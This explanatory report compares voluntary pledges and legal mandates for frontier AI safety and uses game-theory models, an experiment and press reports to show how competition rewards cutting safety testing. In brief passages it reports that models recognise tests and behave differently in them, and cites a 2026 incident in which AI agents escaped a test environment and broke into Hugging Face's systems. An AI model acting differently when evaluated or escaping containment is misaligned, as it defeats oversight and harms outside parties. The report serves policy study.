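# Mandatory Rules and Voluntary Norms for Frontier AI Safety, and How Each Affects the Incentive to Cut Corners

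## What frontier safety practice is and who can require it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A frontier model can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a network or a novice work with a dangerous pathogen, and a model can also do damage that nobody asked for. Safety practices are the steps developers take to find and reduce these harms.

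Safety practices take time and money, and frontier AI companies compete on speed, so it matters who asks for a practice and what happens to a company that drops it. A voluntary norm is a practice that a company adopts or promises without being legally required to. A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty or the power to stop an activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reported that most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

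### What developers do

Safety work starts before a model is finished. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so staff and automated tools need to monitor a model during training and while employees use it. The company also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn an input into an output, because anyone who copies them has the model. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, companies promised to restrict access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

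Frontier safety practice includes testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. Fixed tests, called evaluations, check whether a model has a particular harmful skill, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn how it responds. A clean result is only limited evidence that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have little access or few resources. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

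Developers can let outsiders do some of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An external audit is broader than model testing because an outside party examines the developer's procedures as well as its model, to check whether its safety practices exist and work.

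Companies describe their safety practices to the public in two kinds of documents. A safety framework is a company's published plan for assessing severe risks from its models and responding to them. Much of it usually takes an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and restrict access. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A system card, published with a particular model, reports that model's safety tests and their results.

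Two more practices deal with problems that the tests and documents miss. Incident reporting means that a developer records cases in which its AI caused harm and shares them with others who need to know. Whistleblower protection lets employees take a concern to the authorities without losing their jobs, which matters because so much of the work is hidden from outsiders.

The nine texts that CSIS compared have much of this list in common. All include a published safety framework (sometimes redacted), a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks, and nearly all include security for model weights. The main difference is whether developers must give outside evaluators access or may choose to.

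### A safety shortcut

A safety shortcut means skipping, shrinking or rushing a safety practice to save time or money. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and has planned six weeks of testing: two weeks of automated evaluations, two weeks of attacks on the model by outside biologists and security experts, and two weeks of repairs and retesting. Then a rival announces that it will release a model in two weeks.

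The developer can keep to its plan and launch four weeks late. It would be taking a shortcut if it ran the automated evaluations, cancelled the rest and launched on the same day as the rival, or if it squeezed everything into two weeks by giving each outside expert a day or so. If engineers found a way to run the same tests to the same standard in two weeks, that would be an efficiency gain rather than a shortcut.

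An outsider may be unable to tell that a developer has cut testing short. The developer can publish a system card that reports honestly on every test it ran, and a reader would have to know the original plan to notice the gap. A shortcut does not always do harm, since the missing four weeks of testing might have found nothing, but the developer cannot know that without running the tests.

### From private habit to licence

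Several sorts of rule might have held this developer to its six weeks. In the table they run from the loosest to the tightest.

| Form of obligation | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private habit | The company | Its own staff | Nothing outside the company |
| Public pledge | Companies, often with a government | Journalists, researchers, campaigners | Bad publicity, perhaps pressure for a law |
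| Industry standard | Industry or standards bodies, or common practice | Peers and customers; a court after an accident | Lost business, or a weaker defence against a negligence claim |
| Pledge enforceable by law | Companies, alone or with officials; a law gives the promise force | A public authority | A penalty for breaking the promise |
| Management-based rule | Lawmakers require a plan; the company writes it | A regulator, sometimes with an outside auditor | A penalty for having no plan or for ignoring it |
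| Detailed rule | Lawmakers or a regulator | A regulator, against a fixed requirement | A penalty, or an order to change or withdraw the product |
| Licence to release | A regulator sets the conditions; the company supplies evidence | The regulator, before release | No release, and a penalty for releasing anyway |

The White House commitments of 2023 are a public pledge that the companies meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also a public pledge. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).) Its signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump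 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball reported the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism.

Voluntary practices can become mandatory. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a common route: one company adopts an internal policy, several companies make a joint promise, the practice becomes normal in the industry, and lawmakers write it into law if too few firms follow it or it proves too weak. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and American aviation regulators later built on them. An industry standard can have some legal weight even before a statute exists. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies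 do, so a developer that skipped a test its peers all run would have to explain why. But a court considers this only after someone has been harmed and sued. Until then, Wildeford notes, a company can leave a voluntary commitment whenever it likes.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is close to a legally enforceable pledge. Companies choose whether to sign. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's S.B. 53 is closer to a management-based rule because it requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally.

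A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan without prescribing the plan's content in detail. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such a rule to a dog's leash, which leaves room to roam but needs a hand on the other end. It compares a detailed rule to a guardrail, which is fixed in place in advance. Its examples of guardrails are the AI Act's requirements on the statistical properties of some training data and, at the extreme, Italy's initial ban on ChatGPT.

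Frontier developers don't need a general licence to release a model in the United States, but the idea has come up repeatedly. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered a government review before release. The order that followed in June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. A White House meeting in August ended in another voluntary framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

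The scale conflates how binding a requirement is with how specific it is. A legislature could enact only a general duty that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a voluntary pledge could name the exact tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats specificity as a separate spectrum, on which lawmakers can choose a different point for each requirement. Coverage also matters, because a pledge applies only to the companies that sign it, whereas a law can impose a common rule, meaning one requirement that binds every competing developer. If a common rule had required six weeks of testing, the rival in the invented case would have had to wait too.

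### Why a private decision can fall short

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the same case launching four weeks earlier is worth $100 million to the developer, and that dropping the tests raises the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point. Dropping the tests then adds expected harm of 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is twice the developer's gain, so the tests are worth doing for society as a whole.

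If the developer would bear only $2 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected loss is $20 million, and the shortcut still leaves it $80 million ahead. The other $180 million of expected harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The part of the risk from a developer's choices that falls on others is called the hazard externality. The term comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), whose model applies it to the hazard that one company's speed creates for its competitors. This report also uses it for the hazard to the public.

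The size of the gap depends on how much of the damage the company itself bears. It bears some, because customers avoid products they do not trust and existing law applies to AI. Wildeford recounts that American regulators imposed a $6 million fine under a 1991 statute after a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in robocalls to voters. With the numbers above, though, the tests would break even only if the developer expected to pay for half of the disaster. Courts may find it hard to make developers pay that much, because harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a design choice, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built a product on it and the person who used it.

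*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers some sign that the gap is real. It says that researchers had for years predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and known how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. This is a judgement by people who work on AI safety rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show how large the externality is.

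### What the regulator does not know

If companies have a reason to test too little, a regulator could set a minimum, but it would have to decide how much testing is enough while knowing less about the model than the developer does. This difference in knowledge is called the information gap. A developer knows what data it trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. It keeps much of this to itself, sometimes for decent reasons such as security or trade secrets. Outsiders can't easily reconstruct it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

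Even with access to developers' files, officials would need the expertise to turn an aim such as "safe" into a test that an engineer can run. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* calls the difficulty of doing this quickly a "technical deficit". The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Coglianese and Crum show how a rule that forbids developers to use racial variables can fail to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race, and the rule may stop a developer from checking for this.

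Nobody, including the developer, can yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output or guarantee that tests before release will reveal a dangerous capability. Full disclosure to the regulator would therefore not remove this uncertainty.

So developers know the most about the risk but have a reason to underinvest in reducing it, while regulators, who are charged with protecting the public, know less. Schuett and colleagues accept both points. They think developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest, and that for now regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Leaving the technical standards to industry also creates what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit", in which private firms decide questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, that belong to accountable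 public bodies.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

Most of these dates come from CSIS, Bengio and colleagues and Schuett and colleagues.

- July 2023: AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- June 2024: The EU enacts the AI Act.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, a frontier safety bill.
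- 2025: The EU's Code of Practice appears.
- September 2025: California's governor signs S.B. 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- By mid-2026: Illinois approves S.B. 315.
- June 2026: President Trump issues the executive order on advanced AI.
- August 2026: A White House meeting produces a voluntary framework.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

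## How competition rewards safety shortcuts

In the invented example, the developer gained $100 million by launching four weeks early. Much of that sum came from customers who would otherwise have signed up with its rival and stayed there. If no rival had been close to release, most customers would have waited, and the developer would have lost little more than a month's revenue by launching later.

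Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give reasons why a lead is so valuable in this industry. Users' prompts and corrections help improve a model, so a product that attracts users early gets better faster. Switching is expensive for customers who have built a model into their work. A company with a better model in-house can also use it to build the next one sooner.

Safety work takes time, skilled researchers, and computing power that could otherwise train the next model, and a company in a race is short of all three. People in the field sometimes call this burden the "alignment tax", where alignment means making an AI system do what its developers intend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the tax as the added computation and time that slow development, and argues that developers undervalue waiting because they fear coming second.

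Suppose two developers each plan six weeks of tests. One cuts its tests to two weeks and wins customers, so the other does the same. Their market shares return to what they were before, but each has done four fewer weeks of testing. Neither can go back to six weeks alone without losing customers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by cutting tests whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had cut them.

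*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is in a racer's interest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) The paper grants that the usual argument for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but disagrees about the payoffs, arguing that racers may overestimate the prize and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

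### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

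A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Shortcuts help less when the maximum skill level, *μ*, is large, because teams then differ so much in skill that dropping a few precautions seldom changes the winner.

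If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 1 more than a loss, so this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. But the team now has a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. Lowering safety therefore raises its expected payoff by about 0.005.

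The other team can make the same calculation, so both keep cutting safety. Each cut makes winning less valuable, because a win is more likely to end in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 raises a team's expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 through a better chance of winning, but lowers it by 0.005 through the added risk of disaster. Neither team can then do better by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what each would expect if both chose total safety.

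With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. If a team knows only its own, the weaker it is, the more risk it takes. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, because a team that is far ahead can afford precautions and one that is barely ahead can't. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

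| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the risk always falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case the weak teams are the reckless ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

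One odd result is that a race is safest when firms don't know each other's progress, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety research. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

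I think the disagreement comes down to timing.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, so what they know can affect only how much safety they give up for speed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch and respond to each other, so a firm may decide not to race ahead because a rival could speed up too. Frontier developers compete over many releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though they keep much of their progress hidden.

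Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high risk of disaster can discourage firms from racing. Both firms race when the risk is low, but racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. This restraint depends on the disaster ruining the firms themselves, and would be much weaker if the harm fell mostly on other people.

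### More companies, less left for safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of its budget into speed. AGI therefore tends to arrive sooner, and a disaster is more likely when it does.

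The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain on average. Above that number the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes a disaster less likely if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more likely if it is above.

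Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model offers one explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. A firm in the model could sincerely want a common rule because the rule would slow its rivals too. In September 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and for mandatory safety rules. A firm could also want a common rule for less admirable reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

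Competition can delay a release as well as hurry it. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it first, and a release shows the market whether the technology is safe. If the firms' technologies are similar and private tests are poor, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing to waiting for each other, and then to a range where neither would release early even without a rival. Rushing is more likely when being first is worth more.

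### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed what people do, instead of modelling what calculating firms would do. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice and progress.

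Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

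Only players who won or tied risked a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing that players behaved differently from their original model, and players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was statistically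 significant in a comparison of players' averages, but not in the regressions, which accounted for several factors at once.

Those regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The researchers used them to look for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, depending on the regression. In the preregistered type of regression, the link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

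The evidence that people take more risk when behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. The findings on copying and catching up are both exploratory, so they need to be tested in a new experiment. They are also associations. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, and the researchers warn against reading the results as the causal effect of a rival's last move.

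The experiment is weak evidence about how companies behave. Its participants bore the risks they took themselves, but the main reason to worry about a developer's choices is the risk they impose on others. Participants received a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5, whereas a frontier company has billions at stake and makes decisions with lawyers, regulators and a safety team involved. Every participant also had a rival, and without a group that played alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much came from Unsafe paying better.

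### How a shortcut becomes the usual procedure

Players in that experiment had a button labelled Unsafe, but inside a company the difference between safe and unsafe choices can become less clear. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept of normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In this process, people gradually come to treat a breach of a safety standard as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

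Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that came back safely made the erosion look more acceptable. Challenger's last launch had already been delayed several times. The night before it, managers expected engineers who feared that cold would stiffen the seals to prove the launch unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. Managers overruled the engineers, and all seven astronauts died.

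Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in such cases. The shuttle story shows two of them: pressure to deliver, and false assurance from past success. The third is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. When Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus by producing the 737 MAX, its own employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Engineers gradually gave a piece of flight software more power over the aircraft while letting it rely on a single sensor. They assessed each change as acceptable, but two of the planes crashed.

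The developer that cut its tests from six weeks to two could drift in the same way. If the launch goes well, managers might plan two weeks for the next model because two weeks was enough last time, and a tester who wants six would have to say what the other four would find. Nobody at the company need feel that they are taking a shortcut. The shorter tests could continue even after the competitor's deadline that led to the first cut has passed.

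How far this has happened at AI companies is unclear. Barkett and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence, and that the departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety frameworks are also consistent with companies learning as they go. Because they chose cases that ended in disaster, their study can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They suggest checking whether changes to safety frameworks follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

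### Reports of shortened tests in 2025 and 2026

Little of the public record on shortened testing is firmly established, and companies' motives are the least certain part. The best-known report appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2025. According to a summary of that report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, and that testing had become less thorough. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023.

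The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model was o3, and that sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless". All of these claims come from unnamed people. Faster testing isn't always a shortcut, but these sources said the quality had fallen too.

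METR, a research group that tests frontier models, wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI had given it an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before release, as OpenAI's system card described. This doesn't establish how much testing OpenAI did itself, or whether a rival's schedule affected how much time METR had.

By late 2026, complaints had shifted towards models that companies use internally. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, allege that internal safeguards had not been in place on many occasions. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. These employees are well placed to judge,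 but their fear is about future decisions and isn't evidence that anyone has skipped a test.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. If Anthropic's account is right, at least one developer has recently accepted a delay for safety despite competition.

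Unreleased models can do damage. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alone doesn't show that haste caused the containment failure.

### Customers, courts and staff

Unsafe products can also cost a company money. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) accepts that developers may have some profit motive for safety if customers demand it or they fear regulation, but thinks fierce competition can distort that incentive.

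Drug makers look like a hopeful precedent because they compete hard to be first with a treatment but seldom skip clinical trials. The main reason is that in the United States, as in most rich countries, a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed the trial evidence. Rivals face the same rule, so a company has to run good trials to be first to market. Market forces also help, since doctors and insurers want evidence, and patients have reason to care about safety because they suffer the side effects themselves.

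Companies have tended to test their products less when the law requires less testing. Before 1962, American drug makers had to show regulators that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and reviewers later judged hundreds of the drugs from that period ineffective. Makers of dietary supplements, which need no such approval, seldom run large trials today. The comparison is imperfect because supplement makers often have no patent to help them earn back the cost of a trial, but it suggests that drug makers test thoroughly in large part because a rule requires it of all of them.

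These market forces are less reliable at preventing harm to people who never chose the product, and customers give the weakest protection. A bank that uses a model to answer its clients will pay for one that doesn't invent facts or leak account details, and a developer might well test more to win that contract. But the bank gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

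Concern for reputation discourages a company from harming third parties only when people can see the harm and trace it to that company. AI companies also partly share a reputation. After a bad accident the public may come to distrust all of them, so some of the damage falls on the careful companies instead of the careless one.

Liability also covers harm to strangers, because they can sue. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer overlooks some of the good it does as well as some of the harm. They find that the interests of a company without rivals match the public's when two ratios are equal: the harm to others divided by the company's own liability, and the benefit to users divided by the company's profit.

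In the example of the six-week tests, $180 million of the expected harm from an early launch fell on others and $20 million on the developer, a ratio of nine to one. With a profit of $100 million, the developer's interest would match society's if users gained $900 million from having the model four weeks sooner. If users gained less than $100 million, society would want the tests and the developer would still skip them. Setting liability correctly would not end a race, however. Choi and colleagues show that rivals can release too early even when their joint interest matches the public's, because each wants to be first.

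Staff are different, since many safety researchers took the job because they worry about harm to strangers. They are hard to replace and can embarrass the company when they leave. Barkett and colleagues point to Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI and went public with their concerns. They also say that several accounts by former staff describe standards eroding over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. The threat of such departures may well make executives more careful, but each departure also removes someone who might have objected to the next shortcut.

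## Pledges, sanctioned pledges and common rules compared in models

Customers, courts and staff give a developer some reason to be careful, but they leave gaps that pledges and laws are meant to fill. Several economists and game theorists have modeled mathematically how much each kind of obligation adds. Their models rest almost entirely on assumptions about AI companies rather than data. They are more useful for comparing kinds of obligation than for predicting how likely a disaster is.

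### The price of a month's delay

In Gan's model, several developers race through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Putting more into capability research ends the period sooner. Going slower gives safety research more time before the most dangerous models exist, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already somewhat dangerous.

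Each developer in Gan's model must decide whether waiting is worth it, as the developer with six weeks of planned tests did. Gan measures the benefit of waiting by the "value of a month", *V*, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard of the takeoff period. (Hazard adds up over time. The total is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small, and higher than that probability when it is large.) A developer's "hurdle" is the smallest *V* that would persuade it to wait.

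Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. Each gets its rewards a month later, which reduces their value by *r*, the monthly discount rate, but none loses ground to a rival. The industry also gets the whole reduction in hazard. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if *V* is at least *r*.

Now let *N* developers decide separately, and suppose for the moment that being first wins nothing. One developer's delay slows only one of the *N* projects, so it reduces the hazard by *V*/*N*. All the developers benefit from this, but each considers only its own benefit and waits if *V*/*N* is at least *r*, so its hurdle is *Nr*. The gap between *r* and *Nr* comes from the hazard externality between competitors.

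In a race, a developer that waits also gives up some of its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan uses *κ* (kappa) for how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early, and *π* for the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. If all *N* developers are level, each wins with probability 1/*N*, and a developer that delays by a month lowers its chance by about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². It therefore loses a share *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its total expected gain. The developer waits only if *V*/*N* covers this loss as well as *r*. Multiplying through by *N* gives a racing hurdle of *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

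Gan's main case has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. With that *κ*, a lead of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdles are then:

- 0.25% a month under a common rule
- 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% a month if the developers decide separately but speed wins no prize
- 0.75% + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5) = 8.25%, or about 8.3% a month, in a race.

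If waiting another month would cut the hazard by 5%, the developers would gain twenty times as much as they lost by waiting together, but none of them would wait alone.

Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and then chose the value of *κ* that produces this behaviour. The 8.3% therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed, and does not measure how competitive the industry is.

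### Restraint, audits and limits on speed

The main case also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From that starting point, different arrangements among the three developers give these results:

| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
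| Race, with 5% of computing power on safety | 50% | 75% |
| One developer restrains itself | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Race, with 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The unlimited common rule nearly stops capability research. The takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, but it still ends because computing power in the model doubles every six months.

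If only one developer adopts the same tiny research share, it achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Its rivals slow down somewhat because they have one fewer serious competitor, but they keep racing each other. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold without enforcement. At the common rule's speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the racing hurdle, so each developer would gain by breaking its promise.

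Making every developer spend more on safety reduces risk, but by less than one might expect, because developers then feel able to go faster. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the new safety share allows, and risk falls to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, risk would be 4.1%. More productive safety research also leads developers to speed up. If it yielded a quarter more knowledge, risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the speedup.

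Gan applies these results to the White House accord of September 2026, which includes controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an accord leaves the racing hurdle at 8.3%, so developers keep racing. Its audits can reduce risk only by getting developers to do more or better safety work. Turning the accord into law would make the audits mandatory but would not change what a developer gains by going faster.

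Even so, the higher safety share under a mandate cuts risk by about 21 percentage points, slightly more than one developer's near-total halt does. Safety rules and speed rules are also harder to separate in practice than in the model, where safety work uses computing power but never delays anything. A law requiring six weeks of testing before release would delay every developer's launch, though perhaps not ongoing research.

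Gan also runs a case in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, which is still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. If Gan removes the contest first and the hazard externality second, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. These shares depend heavily on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, compared with 65% in the main case.

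The set-up doesn't work if the risk is below about 11.8%, because no value of *κ* then makes developers choose the 50% research share that Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk from AI. They don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but a reader who thinks the risk is that low can't learn much from these numbers.

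All of these inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The most important limitation for studying safety shortcuts is that Gan imposes the developers' safety effort on them. If they could choose it, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. So the model can show how developers respond to a safety requirement, but not whether competition would make them skimp without one. The developers also choose one research share for the whole period and can't react to each other during it. The common rule in the table is the one that is best for the developers, and it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from faster progress.

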